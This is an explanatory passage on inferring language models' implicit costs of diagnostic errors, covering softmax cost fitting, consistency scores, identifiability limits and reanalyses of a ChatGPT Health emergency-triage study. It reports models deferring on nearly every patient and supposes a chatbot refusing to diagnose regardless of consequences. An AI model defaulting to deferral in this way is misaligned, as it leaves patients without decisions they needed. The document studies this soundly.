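The decision prompt again asks whether the model can decide and what it would decide if it had to. A model that answers that it cannot decide counts as deferring, whatever its forced choice. Otherwise, the forced choice counts as its diagnosis. This baseline prompt doesn't mention costs or explain what would happen to a patient after a deferral.

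### From costs to choice probabilities

The cost function is the same as in the earlier deferral example, but its three costs, c_FP, c_FN and c_defer, are now unknown. Given a belief p that the patient is ill, the expected cost L is (1 − p) × c_FP for "ill", p × c_FN for "not ill" and c_defer for "defer".

To allow for choices that vary, Yamin and colleagues add a random part to each action's cost, as in McFadden's models. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of each action takes the logit form:

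Pr(a | p) = exp(−L_a(p)/β) / Σ_b exp(−L_b(p)/β).

This formula is called a *softmax*. The sum in the denominator runs over all three actions, and β sets the size of the random part. When β is small, the model nearly always takes the lowest-cost action.

For any trial set of costs, the formula gives a probability for each decision the model actually made. The fit searches for the costs that maximize the log-likelihood,

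Σ_i log Pr(a_i | p_i),

where a_i is the recorded action for case i and p_i the elicited belief. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so these are the costs under which the whole record of decisions is most probable.

The fit can recover only the ratios among the costs and β. Multiplying all three costs and β by ten leaves every L/β unchanged, so every choice probability also stays the same. More data therefore can't distinguish large costs with a lot of randomness from small costs with little randomness. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting β to 1 and reporting c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

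With β fixed, more consistent choices produce larger fitted costs. In the earlier deferral example, the costs were 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.4 for a deferral. At a belief of 30 percent, deferral has the lowest expected cost, and the formula gives it a probability of 48 percent. Multiplying all three costs by 10 keeps their ratios the same but raises the probability of deferral to 95 percent.

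### A fit by hand

With only two actions, the fit reduces to a standard method. Take the man with the tight chest again, whom the model either refers or does not. Under the softmax, the log-odds of referral equal the expected cost of not referring minus the expected cost of referring:

log-odds = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = −c_FP + (c_FP + c_FN) × p.

This is a logistic regression of referral on belief. The intercept is −c_FP and the slope is c_FP + c_FN.

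Suppose the regression gives an intercept of −2 and a slope of 14. Then c_FP is 2 and c_FN is 12, so the cost ratio is 6. The log-odds are zero at p = 2/14, or 1/7, so the model is equally likely to refer or not at a belief of about 14 percent. The formula for p* gives the same threshold for a ratio of 6. With these costs, the model refers 21 percent of patients at a belief of 5 percent, 52 percent at a belief of 15 percent and 90 percent at a belief of 30 percent.

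Three decisions are enough to show why the fit would favour these costs over others. Suppose the model sees one patient at each of those beliefs and refers all but the one at 5 percent. With costs of 2 and 12, the probability of these choices is 0.79 × 0.52 × 0.90, or 0.37. With costs of 7 and 7, which treat the two errors as equally bad, the probability is about 0.0004.

Three decisions are too few to determine a single answer, though. Any strict threshold between 5 and 15 percent would fit them perfectly, and the likelihood keeps rising as the costs grow relative to the random part. In that case, the decisions can only narrow the ratio of the costs to a range, here from 5.7 to 19.

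### How often the choices match the fitted costs

The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the model took the cheapest action under the fitted costs, leaving out the random term. Yamin and colleagues report these scores for the baseline prompt:

| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.7 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 98.6 | 82.2 |
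| GPT-5, high reasoning | 84.3 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 61.1 | 93.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 75.2 | 61.3 |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match about a third of the time, so the averages of 61 to 82 percent are well above chance. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are substantially but imperfectly internally consistent. They also found that some models almost always defer in some settings, which puts the fitted cost of deferral close to zero relative to the cost of a false positive. They interpret this as a preference for avoiding wrong diagnoses that is strong enough to make deferral the default.

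### Constant choices

Suppose a model defers on every patient. The likelihood is highest when deferral has zero cost and both errors have the maximum cost the software allows. Any ratio between the two error costs fits equally well, since the model never chose between the two diagnoses. Its consistency score is still 100 percent. If the model instead called a few patients ill and deferred on the rest, the fit would still put no upper limit on the cost of a missed case.

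This is an extreme case of a problem that Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analysed in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, which is when an observer can infer someone's costs from a series of yes-or-no decisions. Their observer knows the true probability in every case, whereas the studies of language models use the model's own probabilities. They show that an observer can learn the threshold only from uncertain cases. For example, a decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result reveals something about how the decision-maker weighs public health against freedom of movement. Releasing a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test reveals nothing about that tradeoff, because nobody would quarantine them.

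Locating a strict threshold takes more decisions when the acceptable margin of error is smaller or when a smaller share of cases falls near the threshold, and halving either one doubles the number needed. Suppose a model believes each patient's chance of having the disease is either below 2 percent or above 60 percent, and it refers only the patients in the higher group. Its cost ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 49, and more patients of the same two kinds would not narrow that range. A small error in the threshold changes the implied ratio most when the threshold is low, as we would expect it to be when missing a case is dangerous. A threshold of 7 percent implies a ratio of 13, and a threshold of 3 percent implies a ratio of 32.

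A consistency score therefore needs a comparison with the simplest prediction, that the model will always take its most common action. If a model defers on 90 patients out of 100, this prediction is right 90 percent of the time without using any beliefs or costs. The fitted costs can do worse than this, even though a cost function that assigns zero cost to deferral would make the same prediction, because the fit maximizes likelihood rather than the number of matching choices. Yamin and colleagues do not compare their scores with this baseline, and Llama's 49.5 percent on heart disease could easily fall below it.

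The diabetes results suggest that the comparison would matter. Diabetes has the highest average score of the four domains, at 87 percent, while the others range from 65 to 73 percent. Yet in the February study, Yamin and colleagues found that choices about diabetes hardly changed with the reported probability. The monotonicity statistic γ averaged 0.01 for diabetes, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the other domains. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which has the best score in the table, γ was zero, and adding the decision to the reported probability improved predictions of the diagnosis by 0.00 percent. Nearly constant choices would produce this pattern. Llama's choices about infant crying changed most with its beliefs, but its score there was only 60 percent.

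Low scores are ambiguous too, because the score depends on how many patients lie near a threshold as well as on how coherent the model is. Suppose a model follows the softmax exactly, has the costs of 2 and 12 from the worked example, and holds beliefs of 5, 15 and 30 percent for equal numbers of patients. It would choose the action with the lower expected cost 79, 52 and 90 percent of the time, respectively, for a score of about 74 percent. If all its patients were at 30 percent, the same model would score 90 percent. Comparing scores between domains is therefore risky.

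Yamin and colleagues also appear to have computed each score on the same decisions they used to fit the costs, since they describe no separate test set. This is less of a concern than it would be for a flexible model. Three parameters cannot fit a couple of hundred patients individually, so new patients of the same kind would probably give similar scores.

Smolin and Wilder addressed both problems in September. They fitted their model on about 64 percent of the cases, used 16 percent to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the remaining 20 percent. One of their measures, R², compares prediction errors with those from always predicting the average answer, so a constant prediction scores roughly zero. For highly capable language models, R² was between 60 and 90 percent. These figures are better evidence that one belief and a stable decision rule can explain a model's choices. However,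 the models are newer, and most of the decision prompts stated a threshold, a cost ratio or the terms of a bet, so the figures do not apply to prompts that don't mention costs.

### Errors in the beliefs

The fit treats the reported probabilities as exact, but they are noisy. The noise makes the estimate less precise and also moves the fitted threshold away from the average report. Suppose a model's real threshold is 1/7, its reports average 30 percent, and a fifth of the variation in them is noise. An unusually low report is partly due to noise, so a report of 10 percent comes, on average, from an underlying belief of about 14 percent. The fit would therefore place the threshold near 10 percent, giving a cost ratio of almost 9 instead of 6.

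Yamin and colleagues ran several checks for such problems. In one, they added random noise to every reported probability and refitted the costs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, but the median change in the baseline cost ratios was at most 2.5 percent. In another, they replaced each report with the average of five. The median change was 1.9 percent for the cost ratio of false negatives to false positives and 1.6 percent for the cost ratio of deferrals to false positives.

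The averaging check is the more convincing of the two. A model's reports about the same patient vary by about 0.1 between conversations, twice the noise that produced the 2.5 percent figure, and averaging removes much of that variation. But both results are medians over many settings, so they could hide large swings in settings where a model almost always defers or where its threshold is very low.

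In the averaging results, the median change in the ratio of the weight on false negatives to the weight on false positives was 0.033 in absolute terms and 1.9 percent in relative terms, which suggests a typical ratio a little under 2. The same arithmetic suggests that a deferral typically gets about a fifth as much weight as a false positive. The two medians may come from different settings, so these estimates are good only to an order of magnitude. If they are about right, the models at baseline give a missed diagnosis less weight than many doctors would expect, and deferral is the best answer under those weights for most patients whose diagnosis is in any doubt.

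In a third check, the researchers listed costs in the prompt when asking for probabilities. This shifted the reported probabilities by 0.11 to 0.22 across models. For every model, the shift was larger than the one from repeating the ordinary question. Using these reports in the fit changed the ratio of false negatives to false positives by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and 0.59 for Llama. Yamin and colleagues describe the results as highly similar, which is fair for every model except Llama. But the decisions in this comparison also came from prompts that listed costs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the baseline. For three of the four models, the reports made with costs listed also matched what the decisions revealed less well than the ordinary reports did, so the main analysis uses the ordinary ones.

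None of these checks would catch a steady distortion, such as that of the model that always reports half its true odds.

### Does "can you decide?" measure a cost?

The fit assumes that the model defers when deferring is less bad than risking an error. But the question in the prompt, whether the model *can* decide, sounds more like one about competence. A chatbot trained not to diagnose people might answer "No" for every patient, regardless of the consequences of deferring.

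A model could also follow a confidence norm, such as committing to an answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure. It would then defer whenever its belief was between 20 and 80 percent. The fitted cost function would count the two errors as equally bad and a deferral as a fifth as bad as either. It would predict the model's choices perfectly, even if the model would apply the same 80 percent rule to a trivial question.

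The forced choices could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model weighs both errors equally, its forced choice should switch from "not ill" to "ill" at a belief of 50 percent. If it switches at 14 percent, the model weighs a missed case six times as heavily as a false alarm when forced to choose, and no single cost function explains both answers. Every reply includes a forced choice, so the data already exist, but the coding discards the forced choice whenever the model defers. Changing the stakes could also help, because a model that minimizes costs should defer more when errors become more serious, while a model that follows a fixed norm would defer as often as before.

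The wording of the forced choice causes a similar difficulty. A "Yes" means that the patient is *likely* to have the condition, so a model that takes "likely" literally will answer "Yes" whenever its belief is above 50 percent. This implies a cost ratio of 1 no matter how heavily the model weighs missed diagnoses. The rough estimate of a little under 2 may be partly due to that word. Smolin and Wilder instead asked whether a patient should be screened for kidney disease, which is a better question for measuring costs because it is about what to do.

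The sample answer in the prompt may also affect models' choices, since it shows a model that cannot decide in the baseline prompt but one that can in the versions that supply probabilities or costs. Models were more decisive when Yamin and colleagues supplied probabilities, and the changed sample answer could account for part of that.

### What the random term absorbs

The random term absorbs everything that affects a choice other than the belief and the three costs. This includes randomness in how a model generates text, any gap between the probability it reports in one conversation and the one it acts on in another, and errors in the cost function. For example, if a model treats a missed illness as worse in an infant than in a man of 70, a single value of c_FN cannot represent that, and the difference becomes noise in the fit. The logit also assumes that the random terms for the three actions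 are independent, but cautious reasoning would count against both diagnoses at once, making their random terms correlated.

Some influences on a model's choices are systematic rather than random, and the fit counts them as costs. In the worked example, the intercept of −2 and slope of 14 gave a cost ratio of 6. Suppose the model also tends to refer people, and would do so three times out of four if costs played no part. Yamin and colleagues allowed a choice rule of this kind in February, in which an agent balances expected cost against departure from a default. The tendency adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds of referral at every belief. Once it is included, the same beliefs and choices imply a c_FP of 3.1 and a c_FN of 10.9, which is a ratio of 3.5.

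Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a general result behind this example in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model an agent as a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. So even a complete record of what an agent does doesn't narrow down what it wants unless we assume something about how it plans.

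Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what the agent wants. The simplest explanations of any behaviour include that the agent wants nothing and follows fixed rules, and that it wants only to do whatever it does. Every plausible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the agent wants the reverse and reliably chooses what is worst for itself. In the softmax, for example, reversing the signs of all the costs and of β leaves every choice probability the same. Setting β to 1 rules out the reversed version, and few people would object, but this is an assumption that the data can't confirm.

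Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough to infer preferences. It must be combined with *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips. This fails when the slips are systematic, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

One objection to the argument about simplicity is that it would also apply to physics. A "law" that merely lists everything that happens could explain the history of the universe, yet physicists use simplicity to choose between theories with great success. Another objection is that although human preferences and biases may be very complicated, the behaviour they produce is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might well refer to them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments against this possibility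 and label their claim a conjecture. The mirror-image explanation is harder to dismiss because it is about as simple as the one it reverses.

Modest assumptions can be enough to infer a decision maker's costs. Laidlaw and Russell consider someone who ignores some of the available information, such as a doctor who overlooks part of a patient's record, but chooses the best rule based on the rest. Under certain conditions, an observer can recover this person's costs exactly without knowing in advance which information they ignore. Cases with real uncertainty make this possible, as they do for a perfect decision maker.

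Eliciting beliefs also removes some of the freedom that Armstrong and Mindermann exploit, because a researcher no longer has to guess how likely the model considered an emergency. The researcher still has to assume how the model gets from belief to choice. This assumption hardly matters for predicting what the model will do with the next patient under the same prompt, because a cost ratio of 6 without the habit and a ratio of 3.5 with it give the same prediction. The predictions differ once the costs change. If a user persuaded the model to treat both errors as equally bad, with a cost of 7 each, the model without the habit would be more likely than not to refer a patient when it put the chance of an emergency above 50 percent. The model with the habit would do so above 42 percent.

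## Separating diagnostic skill from the choice of threshold in emergency triage

Comparing a model's decisions with its own probabilities shows how it weighs errors, but not whether the probabilities are accurate. If a model tells someone with an emergency to wait, it may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and applied too high a threshold. A researcher who also knows which patients needed emergency care can often tell these explanations apart. The best-known attempt uses triage cases that physicians at Mount Sinai in New York gave to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, in January 2026. Economists had already encountered the same problem in studies of radiologists and judges.

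### Radiologists and judges

Two radiologists who read similar chest X-rays may diagnose pneumonia at very different rates. If they are equally skilled and differ only in how they weigh errors, they are at different points on the same ROC curve, and the one who diagnoses more patients should miss fewer cases. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested this prediction in US veterans' hospitals, where patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and turned out to have the disease soon afterwards.

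The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also tended to miss more cases. Differences in preference alone can't produce that pattern, so some radiologists must have been less skilled than others. Chan and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions to skill. They also found that less skilled radiologists tend to diagnose pneumonia on weaker signs, which is sensible for someone who reads images poorly and considers a miss worse than a false alarm. A high rate of diagnosis therefore doesn't by itself reveal a doctor's preferences.

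Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when we can blame someone's choices on bad predictions. His example is New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants awaiting trial. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, but may also care about something other than risk, or have learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic of a defendant could affect the judge's values directly, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with some combination of values and private information.

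Researchers can test for misrankings if they assume that some characteristics, such as past misconduct before trial, matter only because they help predict whether the defendant will return to court. Suppose the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to appear 40 percent of the time, while those she detains from a comparable group would have failed to appear at most 20 percent of the time. No weighting of the two errors justifies both decisions. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, so Rambachan uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to put limits on how often they would have failed to appear. He estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes.

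Written triage cases don't have this missing-data problem, because physicians label every case whatever the model advises. But each label is a physician's opinion about what the patient needs, whereas Chan and colleagues could see who later turned out to be ill.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes, for a total of 960 responses.

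The prompt required one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52 percent) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Results varied widely across the four emergency vignettes.

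| Emergency vignette | Responses that missed it |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

(Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.) The tool missed none of the 128 cases in a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection.

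The tool also erred in the other direction. Of 128 patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 83 to a doctor and none to the emergency department. Both errors could arise if the tool gave a small penalty to a doctor's appointment and a large one to an emergency visit. They could also come from a habit of avoiding the extreme answers on a scale, which is how Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret the pattern. The tool's explanations don't show which account is right. For the asthma patient, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. We can't tell whether it assigned respiratory failure a low probability or tolerated a high one.

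OpenAI objected to the test rather than to the count. A spokesperson told NPR that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). According to DHInsights, the company also said it designed the tool for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because real users leave out symptoms that a written vignette includes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the study, called for routine independent evaluation.

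### The same cases as a threshold problem

In July, Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the cases to test whether the failures came from poor probability estimates or from the choice of threshold. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed to be admitted to the emergency room now and for a yes-or-no decision on admission. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health; Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5; and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations.

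The main analysis uses 576 cases: the 64 clear emergencies and 512 cases that the physicians placed below the emergency level. It leaves out 384 borderline cases, in which the patient needed prompt attention but the physicians were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. A second analysis, of 1,248 cases, includes these, adds 288 from the supplementary tests, and counts all borderline cases as emergencies. This gives 640 emergencies, 448 of them borderline. A model that sent all 448 of those patients to a doctor the next day would have made no clear mistake, but this definition would count it as missing 70 percent of the emergencies. The main set is therefore the better test of dangerous errors, although it has far fewer emergencies.

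The areas under the ROC curves were between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set and between 0.86 and 0.94 on the expanded set. ChatGPT Health's published decisions identified 48 percent of the emergencies in the main set, with false alarms on about 10 percent of the other cases. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the other models that Yamin and colleagues highlight identified 94 to 100 percent, with false alarms on 12 to 28 percent. Since all the models ranked patients well, the researchers hypothesized that the differences in performance came mostly from implicit preferences.

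They also fitted a default cost ratio for each configuration, using the logistic method described earlier and all 1,248 cases. This step doesn't use the physicians' labels, so the classification of borderline cases doesn't affect it. The ratios ranged from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies and varied both between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that switched a model to a higher reasoning setting could therefore unintentionally change its triage policy. In most configurations, the fitted rule matched 80 to 100 percent of the decisions.

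Finally, Yamin and colleagues stated in the prompt how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Across these ratios, the models' decisions covered most of their ROC curves. (A later section covers how closely each model follows a given ratio.) When the prompt told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. It is unclear from the paper whether this rise is relative or in percentage points. Starting from the tool's 48 percent, a relative rise would give 72 percent and a percentage-point rise would give 98. On the expanded set, the rise was roughly 30 percent, and unnecessary referrals increased slightly.

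### The part of the gap that no threshold explains

The improvement on the main set is encouraging, but it doesn't fit well with the claim that the threshold was the problem. Lowering a threshold moves a model along its ROC curve, so it normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. A model that catches many more emergencies with no more false alarms has mostly moved up towards the curve from below it.

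Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool was below the ROC curve, meaning that a threshold on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. To illustrate how large this part of the gap could be, suppose the scores of emergencies and non-emergencies follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. A threshold with a 10 percent false-alarm rate then catches about 85 percent of emergencies, and one with a 20 percent rate catches about 93 percent. A threshold that catches only 48 percent would cause false alarms in about 1 percent of non-emergencies, not 10 percent.

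On this curve, a tool that catches 48 percent with 10 percent false alarms is 45 points short of the 93 percent it could reach. Lowering the threshold would recover 8 of those points, and something else accounts for the other 37. The real curves have different shapes, but 0.95 is the lowest area reported, and a larger area would usually make the unexplained part larger. The other models' defaults also suggest that the threshold explains only part of the gap. Those models caught nearly every emergency, and their lowest false-alarm rate was 12 percent, barely above the tool's. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a preference against over-referral can explain much of the under-triage, which seems too strong for the main set. The unexplained gap is smaller on the expanded set, where most of the misses are borderline cases.

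They suggest that the tool may not have followed a single consistent cost function. It may also have estimated the risks differently from GPT-5-mini. Nobody can check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning is the best available stand-in because, of all the models, it agreed most often with the tool's published decisions, but the two could still differ on the cases that matter.

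The question format also differed, with ChatGPT Health choosing among four levels of urgency and GPT-5-mini answering yes or no. A model inclined to compromise can choose "within 24 to 48 hours" from the four levels, but a yes-or-no question has no middle option. This may be why the fitted defaults, which all come from yes-or-no answers, lean towards safety while ChatGPT Health appeared to lean the other way. Asking GPT-5-mini the original four-way question would show how much the format matters.

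Besides stating the costs, the cost prompt described the model as trained in decision analysis and instructed it to minimize expected cost given the probabilities. That wording could make a model use its own estimate more carefully, which would move it towards the curve whatever the costs were. Yamin and colleagues also ran a prompt with equal costs, and comparing it with the default would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the cost ratio.

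### Four vignettes and a disputed label

Ramaswamy and colleagues confirm that the 64 emergencies are 16 variants of each of four vignettes. The four vignettes describe only two conditions. Variants of the same vignette share all their clinical facts, so a model that misses one will probably miss many of the others.

The tool's miss rate of 52 percent is an average of 88 percent for asthma and 16 percent for ketoacidosis, and a test with two other conditions could have produced almost any number. If the 64 responses were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 39 to 64 percent. If we instead treat the four vignettes as the sample, the standard error rises from 6 points to 22, and the interval runs from 0 to 100 percent. The 64 responses contain about as much information about emergencies in general as five independent ones would.

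The ROC areas have the same weakness. The main set allows 32,768 comparisons between an emergency and a non-emergency, but they come from only 128 pairs of vignettes. The area averages over four emergency vignettes with equal weight, so an area of 0.95 guarantees that even the worst-ranked of them outranked at least 80 percent of the non-emergencies on average. It provides little evidence of how the model would rank a fifth emergency. Yamin and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling cases, and resampling whole vignettes would give wider ones. The default cost ratios are better supported because they draw on 78 vignettes.

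The asthma label is also open to dispute. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of the 60 vignettes, using the original prompt. The models missed 8 of 48 emergencies, or 17 percent, and all 8 misses were on the asthma attack without findings. A clinician on the team disagreed that this patient had to go to the emergency department at once, because he could still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler.

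If the clinician is right and both asthma vignettes belong in the next lower urgency category, ChatGPT Health caught 27 of the 32 remaining emergencies, or 84 percent, and its false-alarm rate stays at about 10 percent. That is close to the textbook curve, although the new labels would also change GPT-5-mini's own curve. One clinician's view doesn't overturn the judgment of three physicians working from guidelines, but a disagreement about one condition could account for most of what looks like a lack of skill.

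The answer format also affects the scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the vignettes in the style of a patient's message. When the models replied to the four emergencies in prose, the scorers rated half of the replies as less urgent than the emergency level. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, 21 percent of the answers were below that level. The scorers put every low-rated prose reply in the 24-to-48-hour category, but many were conditional plans. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A scorer has to reduce that plan to one level, and a cost ratio fitted to the scores would suggest that the models give missed emergencies less weight when they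 answer in prose.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because each format produced new replies. An earlier version of the paper attributed the failures to format and "not model capability", and the new title is more cautious.

### A loss between reading and answering

According to a rival account, the failure occurs when a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside three small open models (Gemma 3 in two sizes, and Qwen3-8B) in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, previously titled *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge*. They gave each model the 60 vignettes as patient-style messages and varied only the ending, which either let the model reply freely in prose or asked it to choose a letter from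 A to D.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to pick out the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. Using activity from the part of the prompt that describes the patient, the probe's ROC area was between 0.95 and 1.00. The probe did worse using activity from the last position before the model chose its letter, with an area of 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, which is barely better than guessing.

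Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The probe was bound to do equally well on the patient's description under both formats. These models process text from left to right and the format instructions come last, so the activity up to that point is the same. Most vignettes also have a twin that describes the same scenario with or without findings. The researchers held out one vignette at a time, which left its twin in the training data, so the probe may partly have recognized scenarios rather than urgency. When they altered the internal features most associated with the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed, so these features correlate with the failure but were not shown to cause it.

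Their behavioural results bear more directly on cost ratios. The smaller Gemma was right in 55 percent of cases when it chose a letter and in 72 percent when it replied in prose. Nearly all the difference came from cases where the patient should have seen a doctor within 24 to 48 hours but the model chose the letter for "within a few weeks". When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option, accuracy rose to 70 percent. A preference about what happens to patients shouldn't depend on the lettering, so a cost ratio fitted to the original answers would partly measure the layout of the answer key, though a researcher might read it as a sign that the model gives little weight to missed urgent cases. The larger Gemma did better with letters than with prose, and shuffling made little difference.

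On both accounts, a model can have more information about urgency than its answer shows. If the threshold is at fault, telling the model how bad each kind of error is should shift its decisions in the expected direction, and rearranging the options should not change them. That information did shift the decisions of the capable models that Yamin and colleagues tested, which favours the threshold account for those models. The shuffling result favours the format account, but it comes from one small model, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same model.

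### When the reported risks are wrong

Most of the models in the reanalysis ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated, which changes how their cost ratios should be interpreted. Suppose a model refers patients whenever its reported risk of an emergency is above 0.2. The threshold formula gives a cost ratio of (1 − 0.2)/0.2, or 4:1. But if the reported risks are three times the true ones, a patient at the threshold has a true risk of 6.7 percent. The model then refers the same patients as a well-calibrated adviser with a cost ratio of (1 − 0.067)/0.067, or 14:1. In general, if reported risks are k times the true risks, a reported threshold of t is equivalent to a cost ratio of k/t − 1.

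The 4:1 ratio describes how the model trades off errors given its own risk estimates, while the 14:1 ratio describes the resulting effects on patients and the receiving hospital. If a hospital wanted 4:1 and finds its emergency department overcrowded, it should correct the risk estimates, because the model already weighs errors as the hospital intended.

Understating risk is more dangerous than overstating it. If a model reports a third of the true risk, a reported threshold of 20 percent corresponds to a true risk of 60 percent. The model appears to weigh a missed emergency four times as heavily as a false alarm, but it acts as if the missed emergency mattered only 0.67 times as much. It would therefore send home a patient with an even chance of needing emergency care.

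A hospital can't use the triage vignettes to work out how large its own correction should be. Emergencies make up 11 percent of the main set and 51 percent of the expanded set because of how researchers assembled and labelled the cases. Real chatbot users bring a different mix of cases, so a model whose probabilities matched one set could be far off for them.

### Choosing a threshold from reviewed cases

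Yamin and colleagues propose that hospitals set the threshold using their own cases. Clinicians review a modest sample, decide which patients needed emergency care, and choose a target ratio, such as 5:1. The hospital collects the model's probability for each patient, tries every threshold, and keeps the one with the lowest total loss under the target ratio.

Here is an invented sample of 100 patients.

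| Reported risk | Patients | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 1 |
| 30% | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 |

With a target ratio of 5:1, each missed emergency counts as 5 points and each false alarm as 1. Referring everyone at 30 percent or above misses 1 emergency and causes 27 false alarms, for a total of 32 points. A cutoff of 50 percent misses 3 emergencies and causes 9 false alarms, for a total of 24, while a cutoff of 80 percent misses 6 and causes 2, for a total of 32. Of these three cutoffs, 50 percent has the lowest total.

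The formula alone would have set the threshold for a 5:1 ratio at 17 percent and would also have referred the 20 patients whose risk the model put at 30 percent. Only 10 percent of them had an emergency, so the model overstates their risk. A threshold of 40 percent corresponds to a ratio of 1.5:1, which Yamin and colleagues call the best fixed utility ratio. Clinicians who want the results of a 5:1 policy would therefore have to tell this model to use 1.5:1. The hospital can put that ratio in the prompt, or it can apply the 40 percent cutoff to the model's probabilities itself, which doesn't rely on the model following instructions about the ratio.

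The method chooses a threshold to suit the model's miscalibrated probabilities instead of correcting them. It works only if the model ranks patients well and the relation between reported and actual risk stays stable, so a hospital would have to choose the threshold again after a change of model or patients. The sample must also include enough emergencies. If 4 of the 20 patients at 30 percent had been emergencies instead of 2, the total loss would have been 30 for referring at 30 percent or above and 34 for referring at 50 percent or above, so two patients would have reversed the choice. Yamin and colleagues mark the best thresholds for each model on their ROC curves, but in the main set those thresholds depend on the same four emergency vignettes.

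## Asking a model to state its costs and priorities

Hospital staff who want to know how a language model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm could ask it. This would take one question instead of a test on hundreds of patient cases, and a user could do it in the middle of a conversation. But a model might answer that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm because its decisions follow that ratio, because a good doctor's decisions would, or because medical texts often describe a missed illness as the worse mistake. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to compare it with the model's decisions.

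People find this kind of question hard too. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects made a series of choices and also wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could then hand their decisions to that agent or to one that learned from their choices. They picked the better match about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Two questions about costs

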